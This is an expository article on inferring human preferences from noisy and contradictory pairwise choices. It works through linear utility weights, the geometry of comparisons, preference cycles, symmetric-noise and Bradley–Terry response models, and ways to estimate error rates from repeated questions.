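# Learning human preferences from noisy and contradictory choices

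## Preferences, comparisons and contradictions

Preference learning, or preference elicitation, means inferring what people value from the choices they make. Market researchers use it to find out which product features matter to buyers, planners use it to weigh the competing aims of a public service, and developers of language models use it to steer a model towards the answers people like better. The usual method is pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two alternatives and picks one. From a few dozen picks, the learner, which is the statistical procedure that collects and interprets the answers, builds a numerical model of the person's preferences that can predict new choices.

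However, people contradict themselves. Someone may choose A over B today and B over A tomorrow, or choose A over B, then B over C, then C over A. No ordering of the three options fits that last set of answers, so a learner that assumes every answer is accurate cannot rank the options. A common remedy is to assume that each answer reflects the person's preferences, with some random error.

### Why ask for comparisons

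Ratings seem to give more information than comparisons, because a score out of 100 can take a hundred values where a comparison takes two, and the scores of two items also show which one is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested that reasoning in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items, then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher.

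The direct comparisons contained fewer errors in all seven tasks, with 17% against 46% for distances between cities and 6% against 18% for the areas of circles. They also took less time in every task, with a median of 84 seconds against 305 for the distances. People apparently do not compare two things by scoring each one first. The difference in errors was modest in the two tasks that had no right answer, which resemble preferences most closely. Error in those tasks meant disagreement among the answers, and the rates were 29% against 31% for product taglines and 22% against 27% for the relevance of search results.

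Later studies of taste and judgment also found comparisons more consistent than ratings. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings by both methods, with five experts for each category of painting. Agreement among the experts, on a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The comparisons required 45,900 judgments against 3,750 for the ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the counts. In a small study with eight people, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, found comparisons faster and more consistent across raters.

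Comparisons carry only relative information, so learning that A beats B does not show whether either is any good. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, note that a comparison between the two worst items in a pool can be decisive and still give almost no information about which items are best, whereas a few cheap ratings would have shown that both were poor. The missing absolute scale matters little for predicting one person's choices, because a choice between two options depends only on the difference between them.

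### Preferences as weights

Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, use a simple model of preference. Each alternative is a feature vector x, a list of d numbers that describe it. The person's preferences are a weight vector θ, with one weight per feature. The utility of an alternative is the weighted sum

θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d,

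and the person prefers whichever alternative has the highest utility. The learner knows every x and wants to find θ.

For example, three holidays could be scored for warmth and liveliness as A = (4, 1), which is hot and quiet, B = (2, 2), which is mild in both respects, and C = (1, 4), which is cool and lively. A person with θ = (3, 1) cares mostly about warmth and ranks them A, B, C, with utilities of 13, 8 and 7. Weights may be negative, since some people dislike heat or crowds.

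Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, applied the same model to a harder trade-off. Participants compared pairs of outcomes for the American heart-transplant system, each described by six features, such as years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the distance a donor heart travels. The 26 participants, recruited from academic communities, each answered about 40 questions and then ten more as a test. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the test answers, or 80.0% excluding "too close to call" replies.

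Among the 13 participants who also explained their choices in writing, the weighted sum predicted 82.3% of answers. Language models that read the explanations predicted at most 79.2%. The result is encouraging for such a small sample, but accuracy alone cannot show whether the answers the weighted sum missed were participants' mistakes or signs that it is the wrong model.

The linear form also keeps the problem tractable. Zilberstein and colleagues proved that if utilities can be any function for which more of a good thing is never worse, finding the best outcome for just two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of features. The linear form is less restrictive than it looks, because a feature can be the square of another feature or the product of two.

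### A comparison picks a side

The person prefers x to y exactly when θ·x > θ·y, which is the same as

θ·(x − y) > 0.

The difference x − y is known, but θ is not. The weight vectors that satisfy θ·(x − y) = 0 form a hyperplane through the origin, which is a line when there are two features and a plane when there are three. Option x is preferred for every θ on one side, and option y for every θ on the other. A choice between x and y is therefore evidence of which side of this known hyperplane θ lies on.

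Multiplying θ by a positive number never moves it across a hyperplane through the origin, so the weights (3, 1) and (6, 2) imply the same choices. Comparisons can therefore reveal only the direction of θ. Researchers fix the scale by convention, for example by making the weights sum to one.

In the holiday example, the differences are A − B = (2, −1), B − C = (1, −2) and C − A = (−3, 3). A person chooses A over B when 2θ₁ > θ₂, B over C when θ₁ > 2θ₂, and C over A when θ₂ > θ₁. The three boundary lines divide the plane of possible weights into six wedges, one for each way to order the three holidays.

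Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a similar geometry for a related model, in which the person has an ideal point and prefers whatever lies nearer to it. The hyperplanes there need not pass through the origin, but they again divide the space into cells, one per possible ranking. Ten objects have 3,628,800 conceivable orderings, but by their counting formula only 916 can arise when the objects lie in a plane. Since one answer at best halves the possibilities, the minimum number of comparisons falls from 22 to 10. Their everyday example is an optician who asks "better or worse?" and finds a good lens among millions of possible prescriptions after a handful of answers.

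### Transitivity and cycles

Preferences are transitive if a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A cycle is a set of choices that breaks this rule, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) point out in *Transitivity of Preferences* that any theory assigning each option a numerical utility requires transitivity, because numbers are transitively ordered. They also distinguish choices that merely vary from one occasion to the next from preferences that are themselves inconsistent, though the two are hard to tell apart from data.

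For the linear model the proof takes one line. Suppose some θ fits all three answers in the cycle. Then θ·(A − B), θ·(B − C) and θ·(C − A) are all positive, yet

(A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0,

so the three positive numbers sum to zero, which is impossible. Adding features does not help, since the differences cancel in any number of dimensions. Nor does a more flexible utility function u, because u(A) − u(B), u(B) − u(C) and u(C) − u(A) cancel in the same way.

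The three two-way questions about the holidays have eight possible sets of answers, but there are only six wedges. The other two sets are the cycles, one in each direction.

### Beliefs, measured in bits

A learner can represent its uncertainty about θ as a probability distribution, called the prior before any answers and the posterior after the answers so far. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each θ by the probability that a person with that θ would give the observed answers, then rescaling so that the total is one. Suppose the learner starts by giving each of the six orderings of the holidays probability 1/6, and assumes that answers contain no errors. When the person chooses A over B, the probabilities of the three orderings that put B ahead of A drop to zero, and those of the other three rise to 1/3 each.

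Entropy measures the uncertainty in a distribution. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. Six equally likely orderings have log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, and three have about 1.58, so the first answer removed one bit. When θ varies continuously, an integral replaces the sum, and an answer that halves a uniformly probable region still removes one bit.

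The information gain of a question is the expected reduction in the entropy of the posterior, averaged over the possible answers because the answer is not known in advance. The idea comes from the theory of experimental design. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) explains that the question corresponds to the experiment and the answer to its outcome.

Suppose the learner already has the answer that A is preferred to B, and next asks about B and C. Of the three orderings still possible, one puts B ahead of C and two put C ahead of B. There is a 1/3 probability that the answer leaves one ordering and no entropy, and a 2/3 probability that it leaves two orderings and 1 bit. The expected entropy falls from 1.585 to 0.667 bits, a gain of about 0.92 bits.

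Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use an equivalent form that is often easier to compute. The information gain equals the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew θ. The second term is zero only when answers are error-free. The gain is then the entropy of the answer, which is 0.92 bits for a one-third to two-thirds split.

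### What a cycle does to a learner that trusts every answer

The simplest way to learn from comparisons is elimination, which Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) describe in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*. The learner starts with a bounded region that contains the true weights, asks a question, keeps the part of the region consistent with the answer, and repeats until the region is small enough. They explicitly assume that no errors occur in answering the questions or in recording the answers. Under that assumption, they guarantee that the region closes in on the true weights at a steady rate.

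Suppose the person choosing a holiday gives the cyclic answers. For each of the six orderings, the table lists a weight vector that produces it and whether the ordering agrees with each answer.

| Ordering, best first | Example θ | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | (3, 1) | yes | yes | no |
| A, C, B | (3, 2) | yes | no | no |
| C, A, B | (2, 3) | yes | no | yes |
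| C, B, A | (1, 3) | no | no | yes |
| B, C, A | (−3, −2) | no | yes | yes |
| B, A, C | (−2, −3) | no | yes | no |

The first answer leaves three orderings, the second leaves only the ordering A, B, C, and the third rules that one out too, so no θ remains. Under Bayes' rule, every ordering now has probability zero, and rescaling would mean dividing zero by zero.

An empty region at least shows that something went wrong, but a more efficient learner may never detect the error. Suppose a person's real order is C, A, B, but they choose A over B and, by mistake, B over C. The third question, A or C, then has an information gain of zero because the learner treats its answer as already settled. The basic algorithm of Jamieson and Nowak skips such questions and infers the answers. The efficient learner therefore stops after two questions and reports A, B, C, with the person's favourite in last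 place. The method of Wei and colleagues can also miss errors, because every cut passes through a point of the current region and so always leaves some weights. A single wrong answer can permanently exclude the true θ without any visible contradiction.

One way to handle contradictory choices is to allow for small errors in each answer. Zilberstein and colleagues take a choice of x over y to mean only that the utility of x is at most δ lower than that of y. Choosing x over y, y over z and z over x is then consistent, and it implies that no two of the three utilities differ by more than 2δ. This works when the options are close in utility, but not when someone answers an easy question carelessly.

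The more general repair is to keep hypotheses that disagree with an answer but give them less weight, as Nowak (2009) does in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* when answers may be wrong. The Bayesian learner in *Preference Construction* (2025) likewise keeps some probability on preference models that contradict some of the answers. Such a learner still learns something from the cyclic answers. Three orderings in the table contradict one answer each and the other three contradict two, so if every answer is equally reliable, the first three end up more probable.

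Reweighting creates four tasks. The first is to model how likely a person with a given θ is to give each answer. The second is to check that the contradictions are errors, because no θ can represent circular preferences. The third is to choose questions while allowing for wrong answers, which changes how useful each question is. The fourth is to detect when the method has failed. Reweighting never eliminates every hypothesis, so an empty region can no longer reveal the failure.

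## Modelling an answer as a true choice plus noise

To reweight its hypotheses, a learner needs the probability that a person with weights θ gives each possible answer. Pallone and colleagues model the process in two steps. First, the weights and the question determine a model-consistent answer, the choice the person would make by following θ exactly. Noise then sometimes replaces that answer with another, and the learner receives only the result.

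### The channel and its assumptions

Suppose a question offers m alternatives. Let Z be the model-consistent answer, the alternative with the highest utility θ·x, and let Y be the answer the person actually gives. A noise channel is a table of probabilities P with a row for each value of Z and a column for each value of Y. The entry P(z, y) is the probability that the person answers y when the model-consistent answer is z, so every row sums to one. In a two-way comparison, the rows might be (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). People who prefer the first option then pick it 90% of the time, but those who prefer the second pick it only 80% of the time, perhaps out of a habit of choosing whatever comes first.

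The model rests on three assumptions, which amount to fixed preferences, Z-only noise and distinct rows.

The model assumes fixed preferences, meaning that θ and the question together determine Z. A person who wants warmth in the morning and nightlife in the evening violates this assumption, because the same question has a different Z at different times of day. Someone who settles ties by tossing a coin also violates it, so the model breaks ties by a fixed rule. The choice of rule hardly matters, because two utilities are almost never exactly equal when θ varies continuously.

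Z-only noise means that, given Z, neither θ nor the earlier answers provide further information about Y. This excludes any error rate that depends on how close the options are. For the person with θ = (3, 1), holidays B and C are much closer in value than A and C, yet both questions have the same error rate if the channel is symmetric. The assumption also excludes memory. If a person recalls choosing A over B and repeats the choice to seem consistent, the second answer provides less evidence than the model implies. Fatigue causes less trouble in principle, because a learner given the rate at which people tire could use a noisier table for later questions. Pallone and colleagues keep the table constant.

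The rows are distinct when no two values of Z give the same answer probabilities. For two options, this excludes only a channel in which the answer has nothing to do with the preference. For three or more, it is a weak requirement. Suppose people who like the hot or the cool holiday best always choose it, but people who like the mild one best pick one of the other two at even odds. All three rows differ, but being sure that a person prefers the mild holiday leads to the same predicted answers as thinking hot and cool are equally likely. Pallone and colleagues show that a question is more informative without such an option. They avoid the problem by using invertible tables, so that different beliefs about Z always imply different predictions about Y.

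### How an answer changes the posterior

A question divides the possible weights into m regions, one for each value of Z. With two options, x and y, the regions are the two sides of the hyperplane θ·(x − y) = 0. We call the posterior probability of region z just before the answer arrives u_z, and we call these probabilities together the question's split.

Fixed preferences guarantees that each θ belongs to exactly one region, and Z-only noise guarantees that everyone in region z answers y with the same probability, P(z, y). Bayes' rule therefore gives, for every θ in region z,

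new p(θ) = p(θ) × P(z, y) / Σ_w u_w P(w, y).

The denominator is the overall chance of y, averaged across the regions. The multiplier depends on θ only through z, so an answer moves probability between regions without changing the relative probabilities within any region.

In a two-way question, the person gives the opposite of their true choice with probability ε, the flip rate. Before seeing the answer, the learner assigns probability u to x being the true choice. If the person chooses x, the learner multiplies the probability of each preference model that favours x by (1 − ε)/c and that of every other model by ε/c, where c = u(1 − ε) + (1 − u)ε is the overall probability of the person choosing x. With u = 0.5 and ε = 0.15, the multipliers are 1.7 and 0.3.

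The order of the answers does not affect the posterior, because their likelihoods are multiplied together. If every answer has the same flip rate, only the number of answers each θ contradicts matters. A hypothesis that contradicts c of n answers has a posterior, before rescaling, of its prior probability times εᶜ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᶜ. Each additional contradiction divides its odds by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 5.7 when ε is 0.15 and 99 when ε is 0.01. The penalty is infinite at ε = 0, where the method becomes elimination again, and disappears at ε = 0.5, where the learner learns nothing.

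This simplicity also makes computation easier. The posterior over many weights rarely has a simple formula, so Pallone and colleagues draw samples from it instead. Their sampler picks a random direction from the current point and draws the next point from the line in that direction. Past questions divide the prior along that line into segments, and the learner only has to multiply each segment by a constant.

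### The symmetric channel

The simplest useful channel treats all mistakes alike. With probability α the person gives the model-consistent answer, and otherwise the person picks one of the m options at random. Since the random pick is sometimes right by luck, the table is

P(z, y) = α + (1 − α)/m when y = z, and (1 − α)/m when y ≠ z.

In matrix form, this is α times the identity matrix plus (1 − α)/m in every cell. For two options, the only wrong entry is (1 − α)/2, so

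ε = (1 − α)/2.

Pallone and colleagues use α = 0.7 in a simulation. With two options, 30% of answers are random but only 15% are wrong, because a random answer is right half the time. With three options, the person gives the right answer 80% of the time and each wrong answer 10% of the time.

Other fields use the same model under other names. Economists call it the tremble model, in which every choice between a pair of lotteries has the same error rate (*A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox*, 2021). Psychologists who study perception use a lapse rate, the share of trials on which a person is not attending. A lapse rate of 5% limits accuracy to 97.5%, because half of the lapses are correct by chance (*Psychophysical measurements in children*).

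Pallone and colleagues justify the symmetric channel as a model of indecision, in which a person picks at random, especially when they have no strong opinion about any option. They add that it suits short questions better than long lists, where an option's position may affect the choice. Indecision fits the model badly, though, because people who guess when they have no strong opinion make more errors on close calls, and Z-only noise doesn't let the error rate vary this way. A constant error rate better describes misreading the question or pressing the wrong button, which could happen on any question.

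Repeated choices give an estimate of ε. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people who face the same risky choice twice choose the same way about 75–85% of the time. Under the symmetric channel, two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Agreement of 85% therefore implies a flip rate of about 0.08, and agreement of 75% implies about 0.15. This assumes the two answers are independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, the true flip rate is higher.

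### A cycle under the symmetric channel

In the earlier example, a person chose holiday A over B, B over C and then C over A. The learner starts with all six orderings equally likely and assumes ε = 0.15.

The first answer, A over B, raises the probability of each of the three orderings with A ahead of B from 0.167 to 0.283 and lowers each of the others to 0.05. After the second answer, B over C, the probability of A, B, C rises to 0.576 because it is the only ordering that agrees with both answers. The four orderings that contradict one answer have a probability of 0.102 each, and C, B, A, which contradicts both, has 0.018. If the learner stopped here, it would name A as the favourite and give that a probability of 0.68.

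The third answer, C over A, contradicts the leading ordering, though the learner had given it a probability of 0.30. The table shows the result, and the effect of asking about A and B once more and getting A again.

| Ordering, best first | Answers contradicted by the cycle | Probability after the cycle | Answers contradicted after a second "A over B" | Probability after the second "A over B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
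| A, B, C | 1 | 0.283 | 1 | 0.414 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0.283 | 2 | 0.073 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0.283 | 1 | 0.414 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 0.050 | 2 | 0.073 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0.050 | 3 | 0.013 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 0.050 | 3 | 0.013 |

After the cycle, the three orderings that run in the same direction as the cycle have probability 0.283 each, and the other three have 0.05 each. The contradiction does not make the learner divide by zero, but it leaves no favourite. Each holiday comes first in one likely ordering and one unlikely one, so each has a probability of 0.283 + 0.05, or one third, of being the best. The tie holds for any flip rate ε, because the orderings that follow the cycle end at (1 − ε)/3 each and the rest at ε/3.

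The learner gained little from the three answers. Entropy fell from 2.58 bits to 2.19 after the first answer and 1.90 after the second, then rose back to 2.19 after the third. Information gain is an average over possible answers, so an unexpected answer can leave the learner less certain than before.

The repeated answer breaks the tie. Holiday A is now the favourite with probability 0.49, C with 0.43 and B with 0.09. B is probably not the favourite, but A and C remain close because the repeated answer supports A over B, while the only direct comparison of A and C favoured C.

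### Errors that depend on the gap

The symmetric channel is one of several response models in use, and they can draw different conclusions from the same cycle. Psychologists developed the oldest of them to describe judgments that become harder as the options become more alike. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that a person perceives the strength of each option with some error and picks whichever seems stronger. In the notation of Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, option i has a true strength λᵢ and a perceived strength

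bᵢ = λᵢ + error,

and the person prefers i to j when bᵢ > bⱼ. Thurstone took the errors to be normally distributed. The person is then nearly always right when the strengths are far apart, and close to guessing when they are almost equal. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (2019) describes the appeal of the model: it matches the greater consistency of people's choices when their preferences are stronger, and it still allows for mistakes.

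The Bradley–Terry model differs only in the shape of the errors. If each error follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the probability of choosing i over j is

1 / (1 + exp(−(Vᵢ − Vⱼ))),

where Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the utilities measured in units of the noise. The same formula is πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), where πᵢ = exp(Vᵢ) is the worth of option i. Hamilton and colleagues trace it to a 1928 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating chess players, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. They also recount a psychological argument for each model. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution tends towards the normal, which leads to Thurstone's model. If it is the largest of many stimuli, the limit is a Gumbel or a related distribution, which leads to Bradley–Terry. In practice the two usually fit data about equally well. Bradley–Terry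 is also the basic response model for training language models on human preferences, according to Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*.

Neither model satisfies Z-only noise. For the person with θ = (3, 1), the utility gap is 5 between A and B, 6 between A and C, and 1 between B and C. With a noise scale of one, Bradley–Terry gives error rates of 0.7%, 0.2% and 27%. To predict this person's answer, we need to know the size of the gap, which depends on θ, as well as which option they prefer.

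With noise, an answer multiplies the probability of each θ by a number that varies smoothly with its distance from the hyperplane. The probability of weights near the hyperplane hardly changes, while weights far on the wrong side lose almost all of theirs. This affects which questions are worth asking. The length of θ also now measures how consistently a person chooses. In the noise-free model, the weights (3, 1) and (6, 2) imply identical choices. Under Bradley–Terry, the second person's utility gaps are twice as large, so their error rate on B against C is 12%, compared with 27% for the first. Chen and Liu instead fix the range of the utility function and estimate the scale of the noise as a separate number.

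These models can produce a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, when the new errors on each question outweigh the gaps between the options' true strengths. If each option kept the same error from one question to the next, its perceived strength would act as a fixed utility and no cycle could occur.

Bradley–Terry also interprets a cycle differently. The probability of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A is

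π_A π_B π_C / ((π_A + π_B)(π_B + π_C)(π_C + π_A)),

and the reverse cycle has the same probability, a property that Hamilton and colleagues call the product rule. The expression does not change when the three options trade places. A learner with no initial reason to favour one ordering therefore learns nothing about the order from a cycle. What it does learn is that the three options are probably close in worth, since the expression is largest when all three are equal. Under the symmetric channel the opposite holds. A person whose true order is A, B, C produces this cycle 11% of the time and the reverse cycle only 2% of the time, so the direction of the cycle is evidence about the order, while the closeness of the options plays no part.

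The two models disagree more after the second "A over B". The Bradley–Terry worths that make the four answers most probable are about 1.52 for A, 1 for C and 0.66 for B, which puts the holidays in the order A, C, B. The symmetric channel gives that order a probability of only 7%. Hamilton and colleagues explain that each option's number of wins contains everything the data can reveal about the Bradley–Terry worths, once the learner knows how often each pair met. A has two wins and one loss, C has one of each, and B has one win and two losses. The symmetric channel instead counts contradictions, and the order A, C, B contradicts two answers while A, B, C contradicts one.

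Contradictions are useful for fitting the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton and colleagues note that the estimates are finite only if, for every way of dividing the options into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. Three consistent answers about the holidays fail this condition. The fit keeps improving however far the gaps between the estimated values widen, so the learner needs either a prior or a contradiction, such as the cycle, to set the scale.

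Some recent models let the noise depend on more than the gap. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue that people are unsure both when two items are nearly identical and when they are so different that they have little in common. They start from the ideal-point model and make the noise in each perceived distance proportional to that distance, so a choice between two items that are both far from the ideal is unreliable. They support the premise with an illustration and an argument, but no measured error rates. The model also violates the assumption of Z-only noise, because the reliability of an answer depends on where the ideal point lies.

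### Lapses added to Bradley–Terry

Bradley–Terry predicts almost perfect answers to easy questions, and people do not always give them. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* treats each choice as coming from one of two sources: a logit model, which for two options is Bradley–Terry, or a lapse in which the person chooses without regard to the question. With a lapse rate of λ and an even choice during lapses, the probability of choosing x over y is

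(1 − λ) × (Bradley–Terry probability) + λ/2.

However wide the gap, this probability never rises above 1 − λ/2. The symmetric channel is the special case with no Bradley–Terry noise, where lapses alone give a constant flip rate of λ/2. Otherwise, the error rate depends on the gap, so the model does not satisfy Z-only noise.

Lapses show up most clearly as errors on easy questions. *Adaptive stimulus selection* warns that a model without them can give a wrong estimate of how sensitive the person is to real differences, because a careless answer to an easy question then counts as evidence that the options differed little. Experimenters can estimate the lapse rate with catch trials, questions so easy that only inattention explains a mistake. In preference learning, a catch trial could offer the same holiday at two prices.

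The table compares the models for the person with θ = (3, 1). The Thurstone noise has the same variance as the Bradley–Terry noise.

| Response model | Error, A or B (gap 5) | Error, B or C (gap 1) | Error, A or C (gap 6) | Chance of a cycle in three answers | Z-only noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric channel, ε = 0.15 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 12.8% | Yes |
| Thurstone | 0.3% | 29% | 0.05% | 0.1% | No |
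| Bradley–Terry | 0.7% | 27% | 0.2% | 0.4% | No |
| Bradley–Terry with 5% lapses | 3.1% | 28% | 2.7% | 2.8% | No |

The rates depend on the chosen noise scale, but the pattern does not. A few lapses make cycles several times more common, because a cycle requires a mistake on at least one of the two easy questions.

### Preferences that vary from one question to the next

All the models so far give the person one set of preferences and explain contradictions as errors. The alternative is that the preferences themselves vary. Chen and Liu describe this as utility that depends on the person's circumstances, and name it as the other common source of inconsistent choices. *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015) defines the random preference model, in which each transitive ordering of the options has a probability and the person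 answers without error according to whichever ordering holds at the time. The chance of choosing x over y is the total probability of the orderings that place x above y.

People can produce a cycle without making mistakes if their ordering changes between questions. Suppose a person's mood determines which of three orderings they hold, A > B > C, B > C > A or C > A > B, and they hold each a third of the time. They will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Each ordering is transitive, but the majority choices form a cycle, which repeating the questions will not remove.

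The model does impose limits. Every ordering that places A above B and B above C also places A above C, so the probability of A over C must be at least as large as the probability of holding both of the other preferences at once. It follows that

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, note that inequalities of this form, together with the ordinary rules of probability, describe the model completely for up to five options. A person who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, but A over C only 60% of the time, breaks the inequality, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than 1. A fixed order A, B, C would explain those figures if the error rate were unusually high on the choice between A and C.

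Random preferences break the assumption of fixed preferences, since Z changes from one occasion to the next. Whether this harms the learner depends on how the preferences vary. Someone might use the ordering A, B, C 70% of the time and an ordering chosen at random the other 30%, with a new draw for each question. Their answer to any given pair then matches A, B, C 85% of the time, exactly as in the symmetric channel with ε = 0.15. The learner can therefore use the channel to recover the usual ordering, even though the person never makes an error. The channel model is wrong for the person with three moods, who has no usual ordering to recover.

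*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of random utility models, the family that includes Thurstone and Bradley–Terry, in which the utilities of different options can be correlated. It proves that pairwise choices are never enough to determine these correlations, but choices of the best of three options are. In the simplest case, all options have the same average utility, so people choose each option in a pair half the time, whatever the correlations.

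Correlations can make one comparison easy and another hard even when the average gaps are similar. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) retells an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which someone would toss a coin to choose between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome. They would certainly choose the Paris trip with a dollar off over the full-price one, but would still toss a coin between the discounted trip and Rome. Bradley–Terry cannot represent these choices. If the discounted trip is almost certain to beat the full-price one, the gap between them must be large, so the discounted trip should beat Rome almost as surely. The symmetric channel also fails, because it gives every question the same error rate. A model with correlated utilities can represent the choices, because changes in the appeal of Paris affect both Paris trips equally and cancel when the person compares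 them.

The kind of variation appears to differ from person to person. Brown and colleagues reanalysed data from 30 people who had each made 200 choices between lotteries. Random transitive preferences best described the choices of six participants, and one fixed transitive ordering with noisy answers best described those of eight. For the other 16, the evidence was either too weak to decide or favoured models that allow cyclic preferences.

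## Telling random error from real cycles

The symmetric channel treats every contradiction as an error. If a person really does prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the channel is the wrong model, but its posterior won't show that. Researchers can test for a real cycle by asking the same questions again and seeing whether it returns, since a cycle caused by error usually won't.

To test whether cycles are real, researchers can first repeat some questions and estimate the flip rate from how often the answers agree. They can then compare the share of cyclic triples with the share that this flip rate alone would produce. Finally, they can repeat whole triples and see whether the same cycles return.

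### Estimating the flip rate from repeated questions

Under the symmetric channel, two answers to the same question agree with probability r = (1 − ε)² + ε². Solving for the flip rate gives

ε = (1 − √(2r − 1)) / 2.

Someone who repeats their answer 82% of the time has a flip rate of 0.10, and someone who repeats it 90% of the time has a flip rate of about 0.05. Independent errors cannot bring agreement below 50%, so no flip rate fits a lower figure.

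Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, shows that the estimate works even for people whose preferences change from one session to the next. Suppose a person prefers X in a share p of sessions and Y in the rest, and answers the same question twice in each session. The chance that the two answers differ is

p × 2ε(1 − ε) + (1 − p) × 2ε(1 − ε) = 2ε(1 − ε),

so p drops out. The preference only has to hold still between the two answers. Preferences do seem to drift over longer periods. In Birnbaum's experiment, which ran for 30 sessions, 21 of 22 participants tended to reverse more answers between sessions that were further apart, and the trend was statistically significant for about two thirds of them. A researcher who repeats questions after a long gap will therefore count some changes of mind as errors.

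Short gaps have the opposite problem, because people remember their earlier answers. Suppose the true flip rate is 0.15, so that fresh answers agree 74.5% of the time, but on 30% of the repeats the person remembers the first answer and gives it again. The observed agreement is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.745, or 82%, and the formula gives a flip rate of 0.10. Researchers usually compromise by repeating the question in the same session with other questions in between. In Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment, more than 20 other questions separated two appearances of the same pair.

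A habit of picking the option on one side can make the estimated flip rate too high or too low. Suppose someone errs 5% of the time when their preferred option is on the left and 45% of the time when it is on the right, an average of 25%. If the repeated question keeps the options in the same positions, agreement is 70.5% and the estimated flip rate is 0.18. If it swaps them, agreement is 54.5% and the estimate is 0.35. The two agreement rates always differ by the square of the difference between the two error rates, here 0.4² = 0.16, so asking both ways measures the bias. A mild bias does little harm, since with error rates of 10% and 20% the agreement rates differ by only one percentage point.

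Position bias can also create cycles. If the screen shows A before B, B before C and C before A, someone who always picks the first option always produces a cycle. Birnbaum shows each pair twice per session, once in each order, so a participant who keeps pressing the same button has an agreement rate of zero between the two and is easy to spot.

### Comparing the number of cycles with the flip rate

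Suppose a person's true order is A, B, C, and they answer each question wrongly with independent probability ε. Their answers form a cycle if they err only on A against C, which has probability (1 − ε)²ε, or if they err on both of the other questions but not on that one, which has probability ε²(1 − ε). The sum is ε(1 − ε), which is half the probability that they answer the same question differently when asked twice.

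| Agreement between repeated answers | Flip rate ε | Cyclic triples from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.03 | 2.5% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 82% | 0.10 | 9% |
| 74.5% | 0.15 | 12.8% |
| 68% | 0.20 | 16% |
| 50% (coin tossing) | 0.50 | 25% |

Many studies find few cycles. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), people compared ways of dividing a budget of 100 among three uses, and 69 of 76 participants gave no cycle in any group of three options. One of the other seven chose (25, 50, 25) over (42, 32, 26), (42, 32, 26) over (25, 32, 43), and (25, 32, 43) over (25, 50, 25). If each participant answered three such groups, randomly reversing about 3% of choices would be enough to explain the seven people who gave a cycle.

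The benchmark assumes that every question has the same flip rate, and it can predict too many or too few cycles when the rates differ. The person with θ = (3, 1) choosing holidays under Bradley–Terry gives repeated answers that disagree about 14% of the time on average, so the benchmark predicts 7% cycles. They produce only 0.4%, because nearly all their errors fall on the close call between B and C. In an example from Birnbaum, the benchmark is too low. A person with the true order X, Y, Z errs 10% of the time on X against Y and on Y against Z, but 30% of the time on X against Z. They produce a cycle 25% of the time, while the benchmark predicts 13%.

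With enough repeats, the researcher can estimate a separate flip rate for each question. If e₁ and e₂ are the rates for the neighbouring pairs and e₃ is the rate for the best option against the worst, noise alone produces cycles with probability

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)e₃ + e₁e₂(1 − e₃).

When all three error rates are below one half, the probability of a cycle cannot exceed 50%. A higher share in a large enough sample means that independent errors around transitive preferences cannot fully explain the cycles.

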